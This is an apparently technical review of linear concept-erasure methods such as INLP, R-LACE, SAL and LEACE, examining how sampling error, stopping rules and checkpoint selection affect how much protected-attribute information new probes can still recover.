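The refit works as a test because LEACE equalises the class means across all its fitting images. When those include the scored images, the sampling error of the scored images tends to cancel the true gap that the eraser leaves. In the simple Gaussian case, the cancellation is exact on average, so a probe trained on separate patients gains nothing from the eraser's sampling error. Including the attacker's images in the refit would have invalidated the test by pushing the scores below 0.5, as happens with cross-validation on erased data.

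| Encoder | Diagnosis | AUROC, original fit | AUROC, refit | Share of leak removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | No collapsed lung | 0.608 | 0.564 | 41% |
| RAD-DINO | Collapsed lung | 0.604 | 0.530 | 71% |
| DINOv2 | No collapsed lung | 0.619 | 0.576 | 36% |
| DINOv2 | Collapsed lung | 0.596 | 0.551 | 47% |
| BiomedCLIP | No collapsed lung | 0.600 | 0.560 | 40% |
| BiomedCLIP | Collapsed lung | 0.576 | 0.526 | 66% |

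Between a third and nearly three quarters of the linear leak disappeared, which suggests that sampling error caused that part. It is unclear whether sampling error also explains the rest. All the refitted scores are below the researchers' detection threshold of 0.578, and the three encoders processed the same patients, so their scores are not independent. But every score is above 0.5, and the researchers prove that some leak within groups must remain when an eraser equalises the overall means while preserving a linear signal about a correlated diagnosis.

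After the refit, the variant of LEACE that erases within each diagnosis scored between 0.483 and 0.539 across the three encoders, so sampling error explains nearly all of its linear leak. The refit had much less effect on a neural network's scores. With RAD-DINO, the network's AUROC after ordinary LEACE fell only from 0.771 to 0.740.

Refitting the eraser would not protect future patients, because it hides the sampling error only in the images used in the fit. The concept could still be recovered from new X-rays after erasure, as before.

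The effect of erasure on diagnosis is separate evidence that the means differed for new patients. Removing information about chest tubes makes a linear classifier worse at detecting a collapsed lung, because 88% of the images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. The researchers derived a formula for how much worse it should become if the erased means were exactly equal. The formula predicted a loss of 0.153 in AUROC from comparisons between patients with and without a tube, but the measured loss was 0.128. When they used the gap that actually remained between the two groups, the formula's error fell to 0.002.

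The same pattern appeared in simulations. With 40,000 Gaussian vectors of 64 coordinates, or 625 examples per coordinate, the formula was off by 0.003 on average. With about 31 examples per coordinate, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029, and correcting for the remaining gap again removed nearly all the error. The X-ray eraser had only about 14 examples per coordinate.

### An INLP result of 66.64%

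*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) used INLP as a baseline for removing race from tweet vectors produced by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. The "race" label records whether a tweet resembles African American or Standard American English. A linear SVM recovered the label from the ordinary sentiment model with 85.56% accuracy. After INLP, its accuracy on the test set was still 66.64%, averaged over ten runs, where chance is 50%.

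This looks like a failure to generalise, but Han and colleagues do not report the probe's accuracy on the fitting data, the number of INLP rounds or the stopping rule. They also leave unclear whether the dimension is 2,304, the size of DeepMoji's output, or 300, the size of the hidden layers in their sentiment model. There are at least three possible explanations.

Unfinished fitting is the most likely explanation for the SVM's score of 66.64%. The researchers trained and evaluated all their models on the same training/test split, which suggests that the SVM learned from the same tweets as INLP. If so, the SVM was a transferred probe, which scores at chance once the eraser has equalised the sample means. Its score would then indicate that the means still differed in the fitting data because INLP had stopped too early.

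Overfitting could explain a leak this large only if INLP was fitted on a small sample. If INLP had equalised the sample means and the researchers had trained a fresh probe on unlimited data, the Gaussian formula implies that the probe could reach 66.64% accuracy through sampling error alone. This would require fitting INLP on about 12,500 tweets if the vectors had 2,304 coordinates, or about 1,600 tweets if they had 300. The full data set contains 200,000 tweets, but the researchers do not say how many they used to fit INLP.

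The third possibility is a shift between the training and test data. Han and colleagues biased their training set by making 80% of the African American English tweets happy but 20% of the Standard American English ones, and they kept the test set balanced. Let a be the difference between the two dialects' mean vectors among tweets with the same sentiment, and let s be the difference between the mean vectors of happy and sad tweets in the same dialect. If the two effects simply add, the overall difference between the dialects' mean vectors is a + 0.6s in the training data and a in the test data.

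An eraser that works perfectly on the training data makes P(a + 0.6s) = 0. The gap in the test data is then Pa = −0.6Ps, which is zero only if the eraser has also removed s, the difference between happy and sad tweets. No amount of training data would remove this leak. But only a probe trained on balanced tweets could learn it, so the leak would not explain the score if the SVM was a transferred probe.

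### INLP on faces and large language models

Two papers from 2026 report much larger leaks after INLP, but neither shows overfitting. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove gender from the 512-number vectors of a face-recognition system. They fitted INLP on a data set of 3.1 million photographs and stopped after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. They then trained four kinds of attacker, including a neural network, and reported the best one, which always identified gender with at least 92% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women).

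The LEACE results suggest that the best attacker was nonlinear. After LEACE, a linear attacker scored 48.0%, while a neural network scored 96.0%, close to its 95.8% before erasure. The linear score is weak evidence about overfitting because the attackers learned from the same photographs as the erasers, which makes them transferred probes.

Öztürk and colleagues also found a gap between training and testing in a variant of their own adversarial method. The classifier used in training never exceeded 51.8%, yet a separately trained neural network reached at least 62.2%. This need not be overfitting either, because the training classifier received randomly perturbed vectors, whereas the system stored the vectors without the noise.

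In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested INLP in 39 settings, pairing 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). They fitted each eraser on 7,200 vectors and trained a new neural network to recover the concept. For each setting, they picked the INLP round that left the least information without damaging another concept too much. Even so, the network was on average about 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

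Overfitting should be severe under these conditions. The widest model has 5,376 coordinates, with fewer than two fitting examples for each. For a strong, balanced attribute, the Gaussian formula gives a best linear accuracy of about 80% on new data once the sample means are equal. In a separate experiment on CelebA, the researchers used only 1,200 fitting images, for which the formula gives 79% with 768 coordinates.

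However, their test could not detect this kind of leak. They split each language data set into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and used the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes. The probes therefore learned from the same vectors that were used to fit the erasure. The 14 points must come mainly from nonlinear patterns or unfinished fitting, and a linear probe trained on new vectors might find a further leak.

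Johansson's below-chance cross-validation results remain the most direct sign that INLP can overfit its sample, but they do not show how much information a newly trained probe could recover from new data.

### The near-chance results in the original papers

The papers that introduced INLP and R-LACE both report test scores close to chance. For INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues collected 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 22,500 words, divided equally among male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. They used 11,025 for training, 4,725 for development and 6,750 for testing. After the full 35 rounds, a linear classifier recovered gender with 49.3% accuracy, the only such score they report for the complete procedure. For the biographies, they measured how erasure changed profession predictions but did not test whether a new classifier could still identify gender.

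The 49.3% accuracy is strong evidence against overfitting only if it came from a fresh probe. The paper's main text does not make this clear, but a transferred probe is more likely. The three-way split contains no separate data for training a fresh probe, although the researchers could have used the development words. The score is also lower than expected for a fresh probe trained on the 3,150 gendered development words and tested on the 4,500 gendered test words. With three classes, INLP deletes up to 105 directions in 35 rounds. If most of these are random relative to the residual gap, the Gaussian formula predicts an accuracy of about 53.5% for such a probe, more than five standard errors above the reported score.

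This argument relies on the assumption that INLP's later directions remove no more of the residual than random ones would, which may not be true. Researchers can test this directly without refitting the eraser, because Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) released the finished projection matrices for GloVe and BERT with their code, *nullspace projection*.

The R-LACE results on GloVe and the biographies leave the same question open. The question matters less for the biographies, because the researchers had hundreds of training examples per coordinate and a score near chance would be unsurprising with either kind of probe.

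Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of CelebA faces, which they shrank to 50 by 50 grey-scale images (2,500 coordinates). They erased glasses, smiles, moustaches, beards, baldness and hats, one at a time. In every case, deleting one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of chance.

Accuracy near the majority-class rate is weak evidence that the rarer attributes were erased. If 2% of faces are bald and the two classes are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76, so the vectors still contain substantial information about baldness. Yet the best classifier is less than 0.001 percentage points more accurate than always answering "not bald".

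Smiling is a better test because roughly half the faces in CelebA smile. Even if the researchers had fitted R-LACE on all 202,599 images, by the Gaussian formula a linear classifier with unlimited new data could reach about 54%. A transferred probe would score within one point of chance, but a fresh probe trained on few images could also score that low.

### The cases compared

A dash in the table means the study reports no linear score on the fitting data. Percentages are accuracies unless otherwise noted.

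| Case | Eraser | Vectors | Fitting examples | Linear probe on fitting data | Probe on new data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pairs | LEACE or mean projection | Llama-2-7b-chat, 4,096 coordinates | About 6,850 | About 50% | Fresh linear: above 50% | Overfitting |
| Utility pairs | One logistic regression direction | Same | About 6,850 | – | Fresh linear: same as without erasure | Unfinished fitting |
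| He and colleagues, faces | LEACE | Four image encoders, 768 coordinates | About 93,000 | AUROC 0.5 | Fresh linear: AUROC 0.538–0.554; fresh neural network: 0.863–0.903 | Overfitting for the linear probe; nonlinear patterns for the network |
| He and colleagues, X-rays | LEACE | Three image encoders, 768 coordinates | About 11,000 | AUROC 0.5 | Fresh linear, within a diagnosis: AUROC 0.576–0.619 | Overfitting and subgroup leakage |
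| Han and colleagues | INLP | DeepMoji tweets, 300 or 2,304 coordinates | Unknown | – | Linear, probably transferred: 66.64% | Probably unfinished fitting |
| Öztürk and colleagues | INLP | Face recognition, 512 coordinates | About 3.1 million | – | Best of four transferred probes: at least 92% balanced accuracy | Probably nonlinear patterns |
| Avitan and colleagues | INLP | 13 language models, up to 5,376 coordinates | 7,200 | – | Transferred neural network: about 14 points above chance | Nonlinear patterns or unfinished fitting |
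| Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP paper | INLP, 35 rounds | GloVe, 300 coordinates | 11,025 | – | Linear, probably transferred: 49.3% | Fitting finished; overfitting unknown |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, R-LACE paper | R-LACE, one direction | GloVe, 300 coordinates | 7,350 | – | Linear, fresh or transferred: almost 50% | No visible leak; overfitting unknown |

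## When should fitting stop, and how many directions should go?

INLP deletes more directions the more rounds it runs, so the user needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping too early leaves the attribute readable, and stopping too late deletes other information. R-LACE takes the number of directions as an input, but because its training fluctuates, it requires a rule for choosing which intermediate projection to keep.

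### A fixed number of rounds

In the INLP paper's experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance. They ran 35 rounds on GloVe. For the biographies, they ran 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on summed FastText word vectors and 300 on BERT vectors. In an appendix on tweet sentiment, they call the number of rounds "somehow arbitrary".

A number of rounds that suits one data set may not suit another. The *bias mitigators* module in AllenNLP, an open-source language-processing library, runs INLP for 35 rounds by default, as in the GloVe experiment. But the module compares two groups of words instead of three, so 35 rounds delete about 35 directions instead of up to 105.

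Fixing a large number of rounds in advance can also remove more directions than necessary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the biography experiments with mean projection, using one direction for each of the 28 professions. Profession accuracy on BERT vectors was 75.2%, compared with 74.7% after 300 rounds of INLP. On FastText vectors it was 75.6%, compared with 73.6% after 150 rounds.

They also measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often a classifier recognises, say, male surgeons than female surgeons. INLP left a smaller gap on BERT (0.065 against 0.083) but a larger one on FastText (0.103 against 0.092), so the extra rounds brought no consistent benefit.

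A user can instead plot results against the number of rounds and use the curve to choose where to stop. Ravfogel and colleagues did this for tweets in which dialect was strongly correlated with sentiment. For the first 180 rounds, sentiment accuracy barely fell while the fairness gap shrank considerably. After that, both fell faster. In their main results for the same setting, INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%. The curve shows the trade-off, but the attribute may still be readable even when the fairness gap is small.

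### Stopping when accuracy reaches chance

INLP can run too long if it stops only when the predictor reaches chance accuracy on the fitting data. In the earlier example, it deleted 27 directions to remove randomly assigned labels.

Scoring the predictor on a development set largely prevents these extra rounds, since noise patterns rarely improve predictions on new data. Elazar and colleagues used this rule in *Amnesic Probing*. But the predictor is still a transferred probe, so its accuracy can fall to chance while a newly trained probe would still predict the attribute.

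Accuracy is a poor stopping measure for rare attributes, whichever data it is computed on. In the earlier example of bald faces, relying on accuracy could stop INLP before it deleted anything. Better measures are AUROC or the predictor's loss compared with that of the best constant guess.

### Stopping when accuracy no longer falls

Another option is to stop when an extra round no longer lowers development accuracy by much. This avoids setting a target, but INLP's first rounds can have little effect even when most of the concept remains to be removed. In the R-LACE paper, one round of INLP on frozen BERT vectors lowered gender accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. A user who stopped at the first drop smaller than half a point would have kept an eraser that left gender almost perfectly readable.

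Ravfogel and colleagues measured a larger early drop on fine-tuned BERT vectors, from 96.89% to 93.52%, but gender was still easy to predict. Waiting for several rounds without improvement before stopping reduces the risk of ending too early but deletes a few more directions. Erasure should not be considered successful if the plateau is well above chance.

### Stopping by a statistical test

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) uses two statistical tests to decide whether to delete another direction. Its method, JSE, is for cases where an unwanted concept correlates with the main task, as when most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. JSE trains a concept predictor and a task predictor together, keeping their weights perpendicular.

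JSE deletes a direction only if it meets two conditions:

1. A logistic regression using only that direction predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common class.
2. The direction predicts the concept better than it predicts the main task.

For each condition, a t-test compares average logistic losses. The first condition resembles INLP's usual stopping rule, while the second is meant to protect the main task. In a synthetic example with 20 coordinates and 2,000 examples, INLP deleted mixtures of the concept and task directions, whereas JSE found the single concept direction.

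Holstege and colleagues trained main-task classifiers on correlated data and tested them on data without the correlation. JSE outperformed INLP, R-LACE and LEACE on synthetic data and two image data sets, and roughly matched R-LACE and LEACE on text. JSE's performance also fell as the correlation grew on the synthetic and image data. They suspect this is because it became more sensitive to sampling noise.

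The second condition makes JSE unsuitable for hiding an attribute completely. In the synthetic example, the concept and task coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Before erasure, the best classifier predicts the concept label correctly about 84% of the time. Deleting exactly the concept coordinate would still let a classifier predict the label correctly 74% of the time from the task coordinate. That accuracy may be acceptable for stopping a bird classifier from relying on the background, but not for keeping a person's gender private.

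A user could apply the first test alone to INLP, but only on data not used to fit the direction. The first predictor can be very accurate on its fitting data even when the labels are random, so a useless direction could pass a test on those data. On separate data, a useless direction would pass a test at the 5% level about one time in 20, and two in a row would pass about one time in 400.

A predictor can fail the test even when the attribute is still present. One with a true accuracy of 52% on balanced classes would pass about 35% of the time with 1,000 scoring examples and 99% of the time with 10,000. INLP may therefore delete more directions just because the user has a larger development set.

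### Extra rounds are a poor remedy for sampling error

Running INLP for longer may not fix a leak that a fresh probe finds but that does not appear in the fitting data. Once the class means in those data are equal, a fully trained logistic predictor cannot supply another direction. Predictors trained with other losses, or stopped early, may still supply directions, but these need not point towards the remaining leak.

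Deleting random directions shrinks the gap very slowly. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 fitting examples, reducing the best linear accuracy on new data from 60.8% to 55% would require deleting about 600 of the 768 directions. Reducing it to 51% would require deleting all but about six. With about 48,000 fitting examples, deleting only one direction would be enough to reach 55%.

### How R-LACE chooses a projection

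For the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues ran R-LACE for 50,000 iterations, alternating one update to the predictor with one to the eraser. Each update used a batch of 128 words from a training set of 7,350, so the run made about 870 passes through the data. After every 1,000 batches, they froze the eraser, trained a predictor to convergence and recorded its loss. From the roughly 50 candidate projections, they kept the one with the highest loss.

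The paper's appendices describe this check in two ways. Appendix B.4 gives the rule described earlier, which ends training once the new predictor is at chance on the development set. Appendix B.5, which gives the GloVe settings above, describes completing the full run and then choosing the projection with the highest loss. It doesn't specify which data the loss is computed on.

A high loss means different things on training and development data. A fully trained predictor's loss on its own training data cannot exceed that of the best constant guess, which is about 0.693 for balanced classes. Its loss on development data can be higher if it learned patterns that do not hold there.

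If a logistic predictor with 300 coordinates learns only noise from 7,350 examples, its expected loss on new data is about 0.02 higher than that of the constant guess. The projection with the highest development loss may therefore be one that caused the predictor to make confident mistakes. In an extreme case, the remaining class difference points in opposite directions in the fitting data and new data. The predictor then does worse than chance on the new data, but a newly trained probe could learn the reversed pattern and predict the attribute.

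A better check would train the predictor on data not used to fit the eraser, and score it on data used to fit neither. The predictor could then learn the real difference, including its direction. This adds little computation, because R-LACE already trains a new linear predictor at each check.

### Why the chosen checkpoint looks better than it is

Choosing the best of many scores favours scores that are good partly by chance. On the GloVe development set, which has 3,150 words, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.89 percentage points.

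Suppose a user scores 50 equally good projections and chooses the one with the lowest development accuracy. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly normal, the lowest score falls 2.25 standard errors below the true value on average. The chosen projection then looks about two points better than it is, so one with a true accuracy of 52% would typically score about 50%.

Stopping at the first projection to reach chance accuracy has a similar problem. If every projection has a true accuracy of 52%, each has about a 1.2% probability of scoring 50% or less on 3,150 examples. Over 50 independent checks, the probability that at least one does so is 46%.

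The bias grows if the user also chooses the rank and random seed by development score. The table shows the average bias under the same assumptions, for development sets the size of those used for GloVe and the biographies.

| Candidates compared | Number | Bias with 3,150 examples | Bias with 39,369 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 checkpoints from one run | 50 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 50 checkpoints at each of 20 ranks | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 0.8 points |
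| The same, with five seeds per rank | 5,000 | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |

The bias is smaller in practice because the user scores every checkpoint on the same examples and neighbouring checkpoints are similar. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves, to about one point for 50 checkpoints and 3,150 examples. It also shrinks if one projection is clearly better than the others, because its advantage then comes less from luck. Choosing by loss also changes the size of the bias, but the cause is the same.

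The table describes a user who keeps only the best result. Ravfogel and colleagues reported the mean of five runs at each rank rather than the best one. They did choose the learning rate, 0.005, on the development set, which adds more comparisons. Their reported accuracies come from separate test words, so this selection bias does not affect them, though they may still come from transferred probes.

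### Choosing the rank

In a footnote, Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest rank that maximises the loss, because deleting fewer directions does less damage. The search should start at one direction for a binary attribute, and at no more than k − 1 directions for an attribute with k classes.

A common statistical convention is to choose the smallest rank whose development accuracy is within one standard error of the lowest. Choosing the rank with the lowest accuracy can delete more directions than necessary. If ranks 1 to 20 all work equally well and their errors are independent, rank 1 has only a 5% chance of scoring lowest. The average choice would be 10.5, so the user would delete about ten directions unnecessarily.

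Some users may want to delete more directions for another purpose, such as fairness. On frozen BERT vectors, deleting one R-LACE direction reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.145 to 0.109. Deleting 100 reduced it only slightly further, to 0.102, and lowered profession accuracy by another 1.6 points. Deleting one direction gave about five sixths of the fairness gain from deleting 100. Deleting the other 99 may still be worthwhile for some uses, but these results do not show that it hid gender any better.

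Fitting on more data may help more than raising the rank. For efficiency, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted R-LACE on the first 100,000 of the 255,710 training biographies. By the Gaussian formula, sampling error alone would let a fresh probe with unlimited data reach about 52.2% on balanced classes. Fitting on all the training biographies would lower this to about 51.4%. Alternatively, Ravfogel and colleagues could have trained a fresh probe on the 155,710 unused biographies.

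### A procedure for choosing and testing an eraser

The following procedure keeps fitting, selection and final testing separate.

1. **Split the data.** Divide the people or documents into a fitting set, a selection set and a final set, in proportions of about 4:1:1. In the earlier Gaussian example, each of the smaller sets would then have about an 80% chance of detecting the leak expected from sampling error. Divide the selection and final sets in half, so that each has one part for training probes and one for scoring them.
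2. **Set the limits in advance.** Decide how much leakage and how much loss of main-task accuracy are acceptable. With balanced classes, ruling out a leak of more than one percentage point at the 95% level takes about 6,800 scoring examples, even if the probe scores exactly 50%.
3. **Fit the eraser, starting at the smallest rank.** For R-LACE, use several seeds and check the intermediate projections with fresh probes on the selection set. For INLP, save the projection after every round. Fit only on the fitting set.
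4. **Plot fresh-probe performance against rank.** Choose the smallest rank that meets the leakage limit and is within one standard error of the best. If the score stays above the limit as the rank rises, compare it with a linear probe's score on the fitting data. If that probe is already at chance, collect more fitting data instead of deleting more directions.
5. **Plot main-task accuracy against rank.** Retrain the main-task classifier on erased fitting data at each rank and score it on the selection set. If no rank meets both limits, the user must relax one of them or use another method.
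6. **Compare extra directions with random ones.** Take the smallest eraser that meets the leakage limit and add random directions until it has the same rank as each larger eraser. Draw them from the span of the data, favouring directions with more variance, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues did. Repeat this many times. If the learned directions reduce leakage no more than the random ones, there is no evidence that they remove more of the attribute.
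7. **Run one final test.** Freeze the eraser and all other settings. Train a new probe on half of the final set and score it once on the other half. Report the score with a confidence interval, along with the number of ranks, seeds, learning rates and checkpoints compared. If the eraser fails and the user changes it in response, the final set has become selection data, and the next eraser needs a new final set.

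## Do closed-form erasers avoid the problem?

Mean projection, SAL and LEACE compute an eraser directly from averages and covariances, so there is no training that could stall or stop too early. But they are still fit to a finite sample, as INLP and R-LACE are. For a binary attribute, all three closed-form methods leave the same linearly recoverable information about the attribute in new data, and so does R-LACE when it solves its minimax game exactly.

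### How the three methods work

Mean projection computes the difference δ̂ between the two class means in the fitting data and removes that direction with the projection P = I − δ̂δ̂ᵀ/(δ̂ᵀδ̂).

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends the idea to attributes with more classes. Its method, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), computes the matrix of covariances between the vectors' coordinates and the labels. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the labels, and SAL deletes the top few. With K classes, at most K − 1 of these directions covary with the labels, and deleting all of them makes the class means equal. *LEACE* points out that SAL and mean projection are the same eraser for a single yes/no label.

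In SAL's own test on gender in GloVe vectors, deleting one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, while deleting two lowered it to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for a binary attribute. The second was probably needed because the code did not centre the vectors or the labels. Without centring, the first direction is roughly the average of all the word vectors, and the gender difference is removed only when the second is deleted.

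LEACE also makes the class means equal, but changes the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

- μ is the mean of all the vectors, so x − μ is a vector's offset from the average.
- W is the whitening matrix, (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the vectors. It rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which also works when some directions have no variance.
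- Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the covariance between vectors and labels. It picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the attribute.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

For a binary attribute and an invertible Σ_XX, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ̂ · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀδ̂), with w = Σ_XX⁻¹δ̂

Here w is the weight vector of the least-squares classifier, which is also INLP's first predictor if INLP uses squared loss. After either LEACE or one round of INLP, this classifier gives every vector the same score. Both methods move the vectors onto the same hyperplane, but INLP moves them perpendicular to it, while LEACE moves them parallel to δ̂, and only the LEACE move makes the class means equal.

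*LEACE* gives an example with two points in each class, (1, 2) and (−1, 0) in one and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) in the other. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection deletes the second coordinate, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, for an average squared change of 1. One round of INLP would put all four points on the same diagonal line as LEACE does, but the class means would still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so INLP would need another round.

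### What the formulas get rid of

SAL took 0.35 seconds to fit on the BERT biographies, while INLP took 35 minutes. On the tweets, SAL took 0.37 seconds and INLP took 100 minutes.

The number of classes also limits how many directions LEACE deletes. The LEACE paper repeats an amnesic probing experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE deleted 17 directions, while twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a classifier could still identify the tags better than chance. Erasing the tags did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about BERT.

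The LEACE paper also compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE at erasing gender from frozen BERT representations of biographies, trying eight ranks from 1 to 100 for the older methods. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small change to the vectors, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

The paper does not state which biographies the gender probes were trained on, so it is hard to know how far the difference in gender accuracy would generalise to new people. If they were transferred probes, LEACE was bound to score at chance. R-LACE only approximates equal means, so a small optimisation error would worsen its score on the same test, which would not measure the sampling error in either method.

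### The leak at a given sample size

LEACE equalises the sample means, so its guarantee, like that of mean projection, is exact for the fitting data but approximate for other data, where information about the concept can still leak. He et al. found such a leak when they trained fresh probes after applying LEACE to face images and X-rays.

LEACE makes a smaller edit, but it leaves a linear probe with as much to recover as any other projection that deletes the same directions. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) shows that an invertible linear map turns the output of one such projection into the output of another, so a linear classifier trained without regularisation makes identical predictions on both. The paper uses this theorem to compare main-task classifiers, but it applies equally to a probe for the erased attribute.

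In the usual Gaussian example with 10,000 fitting examples, the best linear classifier therefore reaches 60.8% accuracy on new data after mean projection, LEACE or an exactly solved R-LACE game. INLP could lower this accuracy slightly, but only by deleting hundreds more directions that also carry other information.

Closed-form erasers should generalise better than an INLP or R-LACE run that stopped too soon, and about as well as one that finished. None of the papers cited here reports a controlled test of this, which would fit all the erasers on the same samples, at several sample sizes, and score each with a newly trained linear probe.

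### SAL with 5,000 labels

The closest published experiment is by Shao and colleagues, who compared SAL and INLP when few labels for the protected attribute were available. They trained a sentiment classifier on the DeepMoji vectors of 100,000 tweets. They fitted the erasers on only 5,000 of these, labelled by dialect, and repeated this with ten random subsets.

The rows differ in how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated in the training data. Each cell gives sentiment accuracy, followed by the gap in true positive rates between dialects. SAL deleted two directions.

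| Positive tweets in African American English | No erasure | INLP, all labels | INLP, 5,000 labels | SAL, all labels | SAL, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 0.14 | 76%, 0.12 | 57%, 0.02 | 76%, 0.11 | 76%, 0.11 |
| 60% | 75%, 0.22 | 75%, 0.19 | 59%, 0.03 | 75%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.09 |
| 70% | 74%, 0.31 | 74%, 0.26 | 57%, 0.05 | 74%, 0.11 | 73%, 0.12 |

The loss of labels barely affected SAL, while INLP left the sentiment classifier close to guessing. Such a classifier treats both dialects alike, so INLP's small gaps between them are not a sign of success. Sampling noise is a plausible cause of the damage, because there were only about two examples per coordinate if the vectors are DeepMoji's full 2,304-number outputs.

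This is good evidence that SAL does less harm than INLP when labels are scarce, but the experiment did not include a probe for dialect, so it does not show that SAL hides dialect better. If the dialects' means are two standard deviations apart, then by the Gaussian formula a linear classifier could still identify the dialect of new tweets with about 71% accuracy after SAL with 5,000 labels, compared with 56% after SAL with 100,000. The fairness gap in the first row was 0.11 in both cases, so it would be a poor measure of this kind of leak.

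Avitan and colleagues also fitted LEACE on the same language-model vectors as INLP. When they allowed up to five points of damage to another concept, a neural network scored on average 18.6 points above chance after LEACE and 13.7 after INLP. These were transferred probes, so the difference mostly reflects how much nonlinear information survives. INLP deletes more directions and also benefited from a choice among rounds.

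### When there are few examples per coordinate

Unlike mean projection, LEACE has to estimate a full covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 separate numbers when the vectors have 768 coordinates. Errors in this matrix affect how far LEACE moves each vector, but they do not make the linear leak worse, because LEACE deletes δ̂ whatever the whitening matrix is.

Suppose again that every direction has a true variance of 1, so that mean projection is the best edit. LEACE moves a new vector along δ̂ by an amount that depends on a noisy score, wᵀ(x − μ). The part of the average squared change that comes from ordinary variation within a class is too large by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n), which is 1.08 with 10,000 examples, 4.3 with 1,000, and about 25 with 800. LEACE still makes the smallest possible edit to its fitting data, but with few examples mean projection may change new vectors less.

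When there are no more examples than coordinates, the least-squares classifier normally fits every training label perfectly. LEACE then shifts each fitting vector by exactly the offset of its own class, just as if the label had been used directly. *LEACE* describes an eraser, Oracle LEACE, that does use the labels this way when they are known. For a new vector, the classifier's score is only a noisy estimate of the label, so the fitting data can look much cleaner after erasure than new data will.

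Shrinkage, the standard remedy for a noisy covariance matrix, replaces the estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a simpler matrix, often a multiple of the identity. Applying it to LEACE would move the eraser towards mean projection and should reduce unnecessary changes to new vectors. It would not reduce the linear leak, since the deleted direction stays the same. Shrinking δ̂ towards zero would not reduce the leak either, because it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

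Reducing the leak requires a better estimate of the direction, which usually means more labelled examples. In Jin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, more labelled examples reduced the leak from mean projection. Extra unlabelled vectors can improve LEACE's estimate of the covariance matrix but not its estimate of the class difference. The user could also use them to choose which coordinates to drop before erasure. If 300 dimensions retained the whole class difference, the best linear accuracy in the Gaussian example would fall from 60.8% to 56.9%, provided the user released only the reduced vectors.

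The papers cited here report no test of shrinkage for erasure. The closest work is a fix in *LEACE* for a different problem. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a language model, LEACE sometimes made the vectors grow until the model produced invalid numbers. They averaged LEACE's matrix with SAL's, choosing the weights so that the total variance did not increase. Both matrices delete the same directions, so the average does too. Averaging fixed the instability, but they did not examine whether it helped with small samples.

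That experiment also shows that whitening can reduce the damage erasure does to a model when data is plentiful. The researchers fitted both erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, or roughly a thousand per coordinate for LLaMA 7B, and tested the model on another 4.2 million. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. It is an open question whether LEACE keeps that advantage with only a few examples per coordinate.

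### Newer erasers that build on the formulas

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLICE for attributes that correlate with the main task. It deletes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the vectors and the main-task label unchanged. Among the projections that do both, it uses the one that changes the vectors least.

The extra condition matters most when the attribute and the task label are strongly correlated. In one version of the biographies data, 90% of the men but only 10% of the women were professors. LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the "professor" label, SAL kept 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it by design. By the theorem above, SPLICE's advantage disappears if the user retrains the main-task classifier without regularisation, and experiments with progressively weaker regularisation confirmed this.

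One experiment by Holsteg and colleagues gives indirect evidence about leakage, although they trained no probes for the erased attribute. They fitted the erasers on 2,409 prompts about 219 professions, fewer prompts than Llama 2 7B's hidden states have coordinates, and tested the model on 101 other professions. Before erasure, each extra point on a scale of male stereotyping multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. The factor was 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE, where 1 means no effect. Both erasers therefore removed most of the stereotype's influence, even for new professions. But the odds depend on one fixed direction in the final layer, whereas sampling error spreads over thousands of directions, so a newly trained probe could find much more leakage.

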